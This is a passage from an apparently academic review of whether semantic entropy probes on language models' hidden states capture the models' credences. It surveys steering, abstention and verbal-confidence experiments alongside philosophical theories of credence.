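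Entropy neurons also help the model when a passage repeats itself. Language models tend to copy the earlier text with high confidence, and the neurons raise the entropy, which limits the loss when the copy is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues traced this to induction heads, the attention components that detect the repetition and act on the entropy neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had earlier tested entropy neurons by setting their activations to fixed values. It cautions that such tests do not show that a model uses the neurons as a general mechanism for uncertainty, and it reports cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy.

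For a one-word answer, flattening the first-token distribution directly increases semantic entropy. A probe on the last layer might pick up the neurons' output, because it can give weight to directions that *W*<sub>U</sub> ignores. In that case, the model would be using part of what the probe reads. But neither study measured semantic entropy, and induction heads respond to repeated text, not to uncertainty about an answer. The studies show that a model can broaden its distribution without changing its most likely token, but it is still unknown whether the quantity a semantic entropy probe reads drives that process.

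### Where the confidence signal comes from

Researchers can also study the probed state by finding which parts of the network produce it. If the probe detected only the form of a question, its score might depend on different components from those that find the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCIURus* for a probe that predicts correctness, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a linear probe on the last layer at the last prompt token to predict what share would be right.

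In the first experiment, they asked questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and replaced the starting vectors of the name with zeros. This lowered both the probability of the correct answer, *m*, and the probe's score, *p*. They then restored the original hidden state at one location at a time. If the same components support the answer and the score, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

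$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If removing the name lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probe's score from 0.9 to 0.3, a restoration that recovers half the lost probability should also recover half the lost score, bringing them back to 0.5 and 0.6. On most questions, this rule accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the recovered probability. The important locations were mainly the early layers at the name and the later layers at the last token.

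The second experiment removed whole attention or feed-forward steps by setting their output to zero. When removing a step changed the model's accuracy, it also tended to change the average score. This relationship was weaker, with a median of 33% of the variance explained, but it was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. A further test removed random groups of steps together and found a stronger-than-chance relationship in all but one case.

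Teplica and colleagues conclude that the confidence signal comes mainly from the process of answering the question, not from a separate assessment. Part of this agreement is unsurprising because the probe reads the same vector from which the model computes its first token, so a change that ruins the answer will usually change the probe's input. The name also carries information about how famous the person is, which could affect both the answer and the score even if the probe doesn't detect retrieval.

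One exception was the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's score but lowered the probability of the correct answer (also "Google") below its level with the whole name removed. Repeating a word can apparently make the model less likely to copy it while raising the probe's score. On some questions that the model answered confidently but incorrectly, the score seemed to follow the wrong answer. This is consistent with the probe responding to how strongly the model favours an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

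These experiments trace the signal in the probed state back to its sources, but they do not change the signal to see whether the model's later behaviour changes. In addition, the probe predicts correctness rather than semantic entropy, although the two overlap on questions where a model's errors are scattered.

### Hedging

If a model used its semantic uncertainty when choosing its words, it should hedge more on questions where its answers vary. Ji and colleagues measured both the hedging and the variation. To measure hedging, they had a larger language model score how much doubt each answer expressed. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", for example, scores higher than "Bournemouth". They call the average score over several answers verbal uncertainty.

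One study found a single direction in the hidden states that controls how much doubt a model expresses. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token for questions that got the most hedged answers, then subtracted the average for questions that got the least hedged ones. Adding this vector to the hidden states at every token made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction extracted from TriviaQA also worked on two other question sets.

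This is causal evidence about hedging, and the direction comes from the same position that a semantic entropy probe reads. But hedging correlates only weakly with semantic entropy. The table gives the correlation between verbal uncertainty and sampled semantic entropy in the models' ordinary answers, and how often each model refused to answer.

| Model | Questions | Correlation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
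| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.59 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 0.38 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 0.05 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.46 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open | 0.24 | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 0.15 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Open | 0.31 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.08 | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | NQ-Open | 0.49 | 4% |
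| Llama-3.1-70B | PopQA | 0.59 | 14% |

Refusals explain some of the low values. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt, yet its semantic entropy is zero because its replies agree. Ji and colleagues regard these cases as a flaw in semantic entropy, since refusing is a sensible response when the model lacks the answer. But refusals cannot explain all of the low values, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often on PopQA, and their correlations were 0.15 and 0.59. Llama-3.1-70B also had the highest correlation on every question set. The mismatch may be smaller in stronger models, but one model is not enough to establish a trend with size.

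Ji and colleagues then built the missing connection from outside. A separate program estimates the model's semantic and verbal uncertainty for a question. If it detects a likely hallucination, it adds the hedging direction *r* to the hidden states, with a strength equal to the gap between the two:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{clip}\big(\text{semantic} - \text{verbal},\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

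The program keeps the strength between zero and a maximum, so it only adds doubt. It can measure semantic entropy by sampling or estimate it with a probe at the last prompt token. The next table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave a confident wrong answer. In the control, the program added random vectors instead of the hedging direction.

| Questions | No steering | Random vector | Hedging direction, sampled entropy | Hedging direction, probe |
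|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 22.3 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

With sampled entropy, the method clearly beat the random vectors on NQ-Open and PopQA, but on TriviaQA the random vectors achieved about three quarters of the method's reduction. With the probe's estimates, the method beat the random vectors only on NQ-Open, although the random vectors had the benefit of sampled entropy. On NQ-Open with sampled entropy, the method also raised refusals from 9% to 20% and lowered correct answers from 51% to 48%.

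The program reads the uncertainty, compares it with the expected hedging and decides how hard to steer, so its success is not evidence that the model does any of this itself. If anything, where the program makes a large difference, the model was probably making poor use of information available in its own hidden states. On NQ-Open, the program raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.69.

There may still have been a link before. The correlation of 0.59 on TriviaQA is consistent with semantic uncertainty influencing hedging, but the two could also share a cause. An obscure name in the question might lead to varied answers and, separately, to cautious wording that the model learned in post-training. Steering along the direction that the semantic entropy probe reads and measuring hedging would test the influence directly. Ji and colleagues steered only the hedging direction, which they had chosen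 for its association with hedging.

When a model does not put its uncertainty into words, a system that receives only its text lacks that information. Shi and colleagues describe this problem in systems where one AI agent passes a search query or tool call to another. The query shows what the first agent chose but not how close the alternatives were. Their proposed solution also relies on engineers, who would attach information from the hidden states. They found that agents were more critical of their inputs when an uncertainty signal came with them.

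### Declining to answer

There is better evidence that models use confidence when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose one of the four, and later saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

The probability that GPT-4o gave its chosen answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. Once the probabilities were corrected for overconfidence, a drop of 0.1 went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in abstention. This confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's general difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or the question's wording. The comparison helps address the worry that models merely recognise hard kinds of question. But confidence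 alone predicted abstention only moderately well (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the difficulty score came from GPT-4o's own accuracy over repeated runs.

The researchers also told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, and at any threshold it abstained more when its confidence was low. But it did not follow the rule exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it abstained half the time, although the rule did not call for abstaining.

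To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B at the last prompt token, where a semantic entropy probe would read. They made the steering vectors by taking the difference between the model's average hidden states on 25 questions where it strongly preferred one of the four options to abstaining and on 25 where the preference was only slight. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. With the strongest steering in layers 30 to 40, this fell to 7.0% in one direction and rose to 66.5% in the other. The vectors were small, at most 6% of the typical length of the hidden state.

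It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. It comes from contrasting questions where abstaining was unattractive with questions where it was more attractive, so it is partly a direction for choosing option 5. Moving along it would change how often the model abstains even if the model had no separate estimate of its own reliability.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to address this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between the real options and abstaining, and 26% to a change in how the model turns a given level of confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it seems, because the shift in confidence is almost the same thing as the decision. The model picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when option 5 is more probable than the best real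 answer, and the shift in confidence is the change in the gap between those two probabilities. A stronger test would use a vector built from the first round, where the model could not abstain.

They also ran linear probes at the last prompt token in that first round. The probes explained 58% of the variance in the probability of the chosen answer and 39% of the variance in the confidence the model stated when asked separately. The two predictions were largely independent. Probes run before the model had read the options predicted almost nothing about either. Multiple choice is unusual because the options create much of the uncertainty and every answer is one token, so the next-token distribution determines the semantic entropy. On an open question, the model has no options to read before the last prompt token, and its answer can take more than one token.

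### Stating a confidence

A model can also answer first and then say how confident it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied where that confidence rating comes from. Gemma 3 27B answered TriviaQA questions, usually in a few tokens, and then processed its own answer and a request to rate its confidence in it. The researchers intervened at several positions to see which affected the rating.

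Steering, patching and ablation had no effect at the last prompt token, just before the answer. Steering at the first token of the answer also had no effect. The earliest of these positions where steering worked was the last token of the answer. It also worked at the line break straight after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final position, where the model produces the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model assesses the answer as it finishes processing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

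To check that the line break holds confidence rather than the content of the answer, the researchers swapped its hidden state between questions. Putting the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings changed the rating much less. When the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the line break, the rating changed in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position. Most ratings still stayed the same, so the model probably has other ways to get the same information.

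The stored state contains information beyond how probable the answer was. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variance in the ratings, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%.

The study also gives a clear example of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. Linear probes at the token after the line break could predict both the rating and whether the answer was right, but steering and patching at that token had no effect. Changing the state at the last prompt token also had no effect, although in one analysis a probe there explained about 20% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break.

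This affects the choice between the two positions that Kossen and colleagues used. Changing the hidden state at the last answer token changes the model's stated confidence, but changing it at the last prompt token does not, even though probing there is more interesting and needs less compute. Kumaran and colleagues steered with vectors for stated confidence rather than the direction of a semantic entropy probe, so this is evidence only about the positions. The answer was also already in the text, so changing the state at the last prompt token could not change which answer the model was rating, only what later tokens retrieved from that state.

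G. and Lindsey found a similar separation for a different kind of self-report. When Llama-3.1-70B judged whether someone else had written the start of its answer, replacing stored information about the prompt could reverse its judgment. They split the resulting change into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise and a part outside them. The first part alone left the judgment unchanged, while the second reproduced the full effect. The model could therefore report on its own output without using its representations of entropy or surprise.

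Steering Gemma 3 27B at the last prompt token changed how often the model abstained in one study, but did not change how confident it said it was in another. Timing explains most of this difference. In the abstention test, the next token was the decision, so any information that affected the decision had to be in the last prompt token's hidden state by the top layer. In the rating test, the model could instead use the finished answer it was evaluating. On open questions, a semantic entropy probe at the last prompt token is therefore most likely to read something the model uses when it has to choose, in its first few words, between answering and saying that it doesn't know.

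## Is the spread of a model's answers a degree of belief?

Researchers can measure semantic entropy by sampling a model's answers, without a probe. How well a probe predicts semantic entropy therefore doesn't show whether that entropy reflects the model's confidence. If the spread of answers has little to do with the model's degrees of belief, a more accurate probe will not reveal those beliefs.

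### Credence as a tendency to assent

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, while a credence is confidence in a proposition, so deriving one from the other takes a rule. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose one that starts from the question "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the probabilities of all replies that assent to *p*, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(*p*), and of all replies that dissent to get ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

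$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p) + \mathrm{ds}(p)}$$

Replies that avoid the question are left out of the calculation. If a model assents with probability 0.72, dissents with 0.08 and says something else with 0.20, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The formula assumes that the replies are sincere, so it would fail for a model that has learned to lie.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think every model with such probabilities has beliefs. A false belief is defective, but a model trained only to predict text works properly when it reproduces the errors in that text. They argue that further training for truthfulness can give a model's internal states the aim of being true, which would allow them to be beliefs. They acknowledge the objection that human raters can reward only what the raters take to be true.

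Accuracy is also a reason for a model's credences to be consistent. The formula allows a credence of 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), and for this pair it is 0.52 whichever proposition is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth in every case.

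This account makes it reasonable to look for credences in a model's output probabilities, but it gives no particular reason to look for them in the spread of answers to open questions. The model in the earlier example named Canberra in six samples out of ten. If asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, the same model might say yes with probability 0.95, just as people often recognise an answer they could not reliably recall. Its credence would then be 0.6 when measured with the open question and 0.95 when measured with the yes-or-no question.

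### Credence as a tendency to sample

A theory about people more directly supports using the sampled shares. Icard (2016), in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, proposes that a person's subjective probability for an event is roughly how often their internal model of the world would produce that event over many runs.

Icard illustrates this with a small neural network that generates rooms. It has one unit each for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and the connections between units make some combinations more likely than others. The network produces a chair 81% of the time if the window and lamp units stay on, and 24% of the time if the stove and sink units stay on instead. It stores neither number, only a handful of connection strengths that together determine the probabilities of all 32 possible rooms. This answers an old objection to subjective probability, that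 no mind could store a number for every proposition it might consider. A language model likewise has a definite tendency to produce each answer without having a list of capitals with a probability beside each.

Some evidence suggests that people's judgements work this way. Icard describes a study by Vul and Pashler in which people estimated the same quantities twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and it was better when the guesses were three weeks apart. The guesses seem to be draws from a distribution that contains more knowledge than any single draw.

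For such a tendency to count as subjective probability, Icard requires that it capture how likely things look from the agent's point of view, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's goals to guide action. Language models respond fairly well to evidence. For example, Llama-2-7B's answers varied much less when Kossen and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' answer shares are also often calibrated. But Hofweber and colleagues do not generally count base models' states as beliefs, even though base models are the better calibrated ones.

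The requirement about point of view is harder to meet. The text a language model samples can express a character's opinion, a joke or a common mistake. Icard recognises a similar problem in people. Someone who keeps imagining a snake reciting Shakespeare does not act as if snakes might do so, and the theory has no general way to separate such idle imaginings from samples that express uncertainty. Asking a plain factual question makes idle text less likely but does not ensure that the samples express a single point of view.

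Consistent answers need not mean certainty either. Icard imagines a die with five red sides and one green. Nearly everyone asked to guess the next throw will say red, although their credence in red is only five sixths. If they answered with a single sample from an internal model, one in six would say green. Icard accepts that sampling does not explain every judgement. A language model that always gives the same answer might likewise be less than certain of it, especially if post-training has rewarded it for giving the best available answer.

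### Whether current measurements find credences

Keeling and Street (2024) take a more cautious view in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, that such credences plausibly exist but have not been proven to, and that current measurements may fail to track them even if they do exist.

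They consider two less literal readings of talk about a model's confidence. On the first, it is shorthand for token probabilities, but researchers attribute confidence in propositions about the world, not just about which token comes next. On the second, it refers to useful numbers that need not reflect anything inside the model. This does not fit many of these researchers' stated aim of making models honest about their internal states. A model might be well calibrated only because it imitates a calibrated person, and the researchers do not regard that as honesty. The literal reading sets a high standard because it treats a credence as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour.

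The argument that language models have degrees of belief is that these would explain what the models can do. Some models can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the surroundings would explain this, but so might statistical patterns that the model learned from language. Probes that predict whether a statement is true do not settle whether models have degrees of belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from the desires. Even if a state did represent truth much as a belief does, it might not come in degrees.

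Keeling and Street note that when a model states its confidence, the number is itself a random draw. Repeated sampling avoids relying on one draw, but the results depend on settings the user chooses. They suggest removing this distortion by sampling at temperature 1 from all tokens, including improbable ones. Even then, they see no established mechanism that would make a model's credences show up in the distribution of its answers.

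Icard's theory could fill this gap because it identifies a credence with the tendency to sample an answer, so the tendency need not be evidence of some further state. The obvious objection is that a credence should explain why the model answers "Canberra", and a tendency to answer "Canberra" does not explain that. More samples cannot settle this dispute, because it is about the internal states that produce them.

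Keeling and Street also reject a formula for deriving credences from output probabilities that is almost the same as Hofweber and colleagues', because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.30, no with 0.05 and "I'm not sure" with 0.65. The formula gives a credence of 0.86, although the most likely reply expresses doubt. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges so that they can test whether a model's hedging matches its credence. If the definition of credence included hedges, the two would be partly the same thing. That is a sensible reason, but in this example the formula discards most of the evidence about the model's attitude. Hedges are also a problem for semantic entropy, because "Probably Canberra" does not strictly entail "Canberra", so a strict clustering rule would count them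 as different answers.

The wording of the question also affects the spread of answers, though clustering them by meaning can remove some of this effect. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a medical example. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for their shared meaning stays at 0.60. Real totals may be less stable. In Dixon's experiments with two models, paraphrasing the prompt left the results largely stable, but changing the order of the evidence still affected them.

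Dixon does not treat the total as a degree of belief. In the example, comparison with known cases might show that a total of 0.60 for urgent phrases corresponds to a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent. That makes the model's output useful as a measuring instrument, but Dixon does not claim to have found the model's "true belief".

### Entropy and the leading answer

Even if these doubts can be answered and the share of samples for each meaning is the model's credence in that answer, semantic entropy would still not be a credence. Ten samples that split 8, 1, 1 over three answers have an entropy of 0.64 nats, while ten that split 7, 3 over two answers have an entropy of 0.61. The first split has higher entropy even though its leading answer has more support.

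Among ten-sample results with similar entropies, the support for the leading answer varies a great deal.

| Split of ten samples | Semantic entropy (nats) | Share of leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

A probe that predicted these entropies exactly would rank the second split as more uncertain than the first, but someone deciding whether to trust the leading answer would want the opposite ranking.

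The best reply is that entropy can summarise a set of credences without being one of them. If a person is unsure which city is the capital of Australia, the uncertainty concerns the whole question rather than any single answer, and entropy is a reasonable measure of it. But on this view, a semantic entropy probe can support only a claim about how divided the model is over a question. To claim that the model has a credence of 0.8 in Canberra, a researcher would have to predict the share of that answer, as Dong and colleagues did for reasoning steps, or the whole distribution.

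### One hidden state and many temperatures

Changing the temperature changes the spread of answers but not the hidden state at the last prompt token, because the software applies temperature only to the token scores. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, halving the temperature lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22 nats. The hidden state cannot be storing a single semantic entropy for the question, because the entropy depends on the temperature.

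For one-token answers, the hidden state does determine all these values together. At temperature *T*, the probabilities of answers *a* and *b* satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_T(a)}{p_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_1(a)}{p_1(b)}$$

The model has one underlying distribution over answers, and the temperature determines how strongly sampling favours the most probable ones. Icard discusses the same formula as a description of human choice. People with the same subjective probabilities may give each answer in proportion to its probability or always give the most probable one, and varying a single parameter in the formula produces both behaviours and everything between them. If the temperature works like this parameter, it is part of how the model chooses a response rather than part of its credences.

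This is a good reply, but it requires a reference temperature, and that choice can change which of two questions has the higher entropy. Suppose a model splits its answers to one question evenly between two options. On another question, it gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and twenty others 0.01 each. At temperature 1, the second question has the higher entropy, 1.10 nats against 0.69. At temperature 0.5, its entropy falls to 0.03, while the first question stays at 0.69. A probe that ranks the two questions correctly for one temperature must therefore rank them wrongly for the other.

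The sampling temperature can even determine which answer is most probable. Suppose a model answers "Russia" with probability 0.4 and "US", "USA" and "America" with probability 0.2 each, where each answer is a single token. At temperature 1, the three American answers lead with a combined probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5, "Russia" leads with 0.57, because a lower temperature favours the most probable string and the American answer's probability is split among three strings.

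Keeling and Street favor temperature 1 because a model typically learned to predict text at that temperature, so these probabilities are the ones that training corrected. This is a good argument for base models but a weaker one for post-trained models, because later training changed the probabilities for other purposes, such as winning higher ratings. Other sampling settings also affect the spread. Kossen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 90% probability. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, this cut-off removes the third and lowers the entropy from 0.78 to 0.55. Their probes therefore learned to predict the spread under a slightly different decoding rule from the one Keeling and Street recommend.

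### Doubt without spread, and spread without doubt

When a model consistently refuses to answer, as in the results of Ji and colleagues, the semantic entropy is zero even though the model is uncertain. Semantic entropy also doesn't distinguish partial refusals from conflicting answers. If five samples are "Canberra" and five are "I don't know", the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for an even split between Canberra and Sydney, although the first set includes no other city.

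Researchers can leave refusals out of the calculation or tell the model to guess. Leaving refusals out gives the mixed case an entropy of zero, which hides the doubt. Telling the model to guess changes the prompt and therefore the hidden state, but it shows how the model's support divides among the possible answers. A fuller description would include both the refusal rate and the spread of the guesses.

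Semantic entropy can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and entropy detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.58. Its poor error detection on these questions does not count against reading the spread as belief, because people who share a misconception are also confident and wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty measures for language models amount to clustering, considers this defence and notes that researchers evaluate their methods by whether answers are correct. A high score on such a test is therefore not direct evidence that a method measures belief.

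*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a case in which a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong answer, yet the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. If such cases are common, the spread does not measure some of the model's uncertainty, and a probe trained to predict the spread would learn to ignore that uncertainty.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a question permits many answers. If a model names each of eight foods equally often when asked to name any food, its entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. It would have the same entropy if it were guessing equally among eight possible directors of a film. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that having several valid answers raises uncertainty scores in every family of methods it tested, because the scores treat permitted variety as missing knowledge. In *Evaluating and Calibrating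 LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B became more accurate as the number of correct answers grew, but most methods rated it as less confident.

### Separating ignorance from permitted variety

Calibration does not remove the problem. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that the average entropy of a calibrated model's next-token predictions has two parts:

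$$\mathbb{E}\,[H(q_X)] = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

Here *X* is the text so far, *Y* is the next token and *q*<sub>X</sub> is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is variety that would remain however good the model was. The second is information in the text that the model does not use. Suppose a model gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 on every question. On half the questions both options are acceptable and occur equally often, and on the other half only one is right. The model can be perfectly calibrated, and its entropy is 0.69 nats on every question. That entropy is entirely permitted variety on the first half of the questions and entirely ignorance on the second.

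*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a question can have several acceptable answers. The prompt may leave out something important, such as the reader's age in a request for a good book, or it may be precise but have many right answers. Most recent methods deal with ambiguity. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) generates several clarified versions of a question, samples answers to each, and clusters the answers from all versions together. It treats the average entropy within each version as missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and the rest of the total entropy as ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty).

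The question "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British series, which ended in 2003, or the American one, which ended in 2013. The table shows the method applied to a model that has learned both dates, a model that may give either date for either series, and a model that names each of two foods equally often.

| Case | Total entropy | Within clarified versions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
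| Knows both dates | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Guesses between the dates | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Names any food | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The method separates the first two cases correctly but groups the food question with the guesses. That question was already clear, so no clarification narrows it.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) measure ambiguity without sampling answers. They generate clarifications, cluster those with the same meaning and take the entropy over the resulting interpretations. They avoid answers because answers mix ambiguity with the model's knowledge. A model that knows only about the American series might give 2013 for both interpretations, which would hide the ambiguity, while a model that is sensitive to wording might answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which would look like ambiguity. Their approach detected ambiguous questions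 with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers, a small gain on a hard task. They explicitly set aside clear questions with several right answers, so their method does not cover the food question either.

Models are also poor at making this distinction themselves. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested whether 18 frontier models could tell questions that lack a single answer from questions that have one but are beyond the model's abilities. Even the best models struggled, and more accurate models were not consistently better at it.

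Hidden states may distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty better than the models' replies do. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Ahdritz and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden states can separate them without labels. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, then tested them on whether a model's answers were reliable. Their AUROC was often lower than an ordinary probe's, sometimes much lower. Recognising ambiguity and recognising unreliable answers therefore seem to depend on different information. Training a probe on semantic entropy does not teach it to separate the two, because both raise the entropy it is trained to predict.

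Hofweber and colleagues' yes-or-no question suggests a way to handle the food case. A model may name haggis in only one sample out of twenty, but if asked whether haggis is a food, it should say yes almost every time. If it names a director in one sample out of twenty because it is guessing, it should be much less likely to say yes when asked whether that person directed the film. Consistent credences in the possible answers cannot add up to more than 1 for a question with one right answer, but they can add up to far more for the food question. A model that says yes too readily would spoil the test, so the test would need to include some false answers as a check. Researchers could then look at questions where the spread of answers and the yes-or-no replies suggest different degrees of belief, and see which of the two a semantic entropy probe tracks.

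## What would make the probed state a credence, and which conditions does it meet?

If a credence is an internal state that helps to cause behaviour, as Keeling and Street understand it, then sampled answers alone cannot show that a model has one. The hidden state has to work like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for this: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The evidence on semantic entropy probes is fairly good for accuracy about the model's own behaviour, mixed for uniformity and suggestive for use. It does not show accuracy about the world, and coherence is hard to test with only one score per question.

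Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't carry over to language models. To learn whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, an experimenter can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. But researchers can read and edit all its hidden states and restart it from the same point as often as they like. They should look for a mechanism that marks a claim as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model then uses to determine what it writes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no such mechanism.

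### Accurate about what?

The accuracy condition requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since misleading training data could give a model beliefs that are reasonable but false. They decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and explains the model's success less well.

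A semantic entropy probe cannot pass or fail the accuracy condition as it stands, because its output concerns the model's answers rather than any claim about the world. If a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe correctly predicts low entropy, but a credence of nearly 1 in that answer would be badly inaccurate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same four conditions to representations of emotion and concludes that accuracy has no direct analogue there, because an emotion has no fact to be right about. Semantic entropy is an intermediate case, because there is a fact to get right but it is about the model's own output.

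Accuracy here could show at most that the model represents how much its answers would vary, which would be successful self-prediction. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the probes reach high AUROCs even before the model answers. But AUROC is the wrong measure for a credence, even one about oneself. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which an agent expects to do best by reporting its actual confidence. Suppose a probe scores every high-entropy question 0.9 and every low-entropy question 0.8, and the two kinds are equally common. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average squared error is 0.325, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

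Kossen and colleagues argue for their probes on the grounds that semantic entropy depends only on the model and its settings, not on the world or on anyone's labels. It should therefore be easier to read from hidden states, and in their tests it was. The argument is stronger if the model is calibrated, because information about the leading answer's share then also indicates how likely that answer is to be right.

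Semantic entropy is easier to predict because the world plays no part in it. This is a good reason to train probes on it, but it gives little support to the claim that the probed state is a belief about the world. A system also doesn't represent every property it determines. For example, a bridge's materials and shape determine the load at which it will collapse, but no part of the bridge represents that load.

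A probe can also be accurate because it tracks a property that coincides with its target. Truth probes have this problem too, because researchers can test them only on claims whose truth is settled, and on such claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of one kind of truth probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. For semantic entropy, the yes-no format of a question is a similar confound.

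### What one score leaves to test

Coherence means that the beliefs should roughly obey the laws of logic or probability, and that the same probe should work on combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Rewording a claim should also make no difference. If a model seemed sure that seven is larger than two but doubted that two is smaller than seven, it would be hard to say what it believed.

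A semantic entropy probe produces one number per question, with no second number for the negation and no set of numbers that should add up to 1. The remaining checks are weak. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.9 when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and with probability 0.1 when asked whether that is false. The entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, so a good probe should give both questions the same score. But the entropies would also be 0.33 if the two probabilities were swapped, so the probe could pass this check without distinguishing belief from disbelief.

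Asking two questions in one prompt gives a slightly better test. If *A* and *B* are the answers, their joint entropy must satisfy

$$\max\big(H(A), H(B)\big) \;\leq\; H(A, B) \;\leq\; H(A) + H(B)$$

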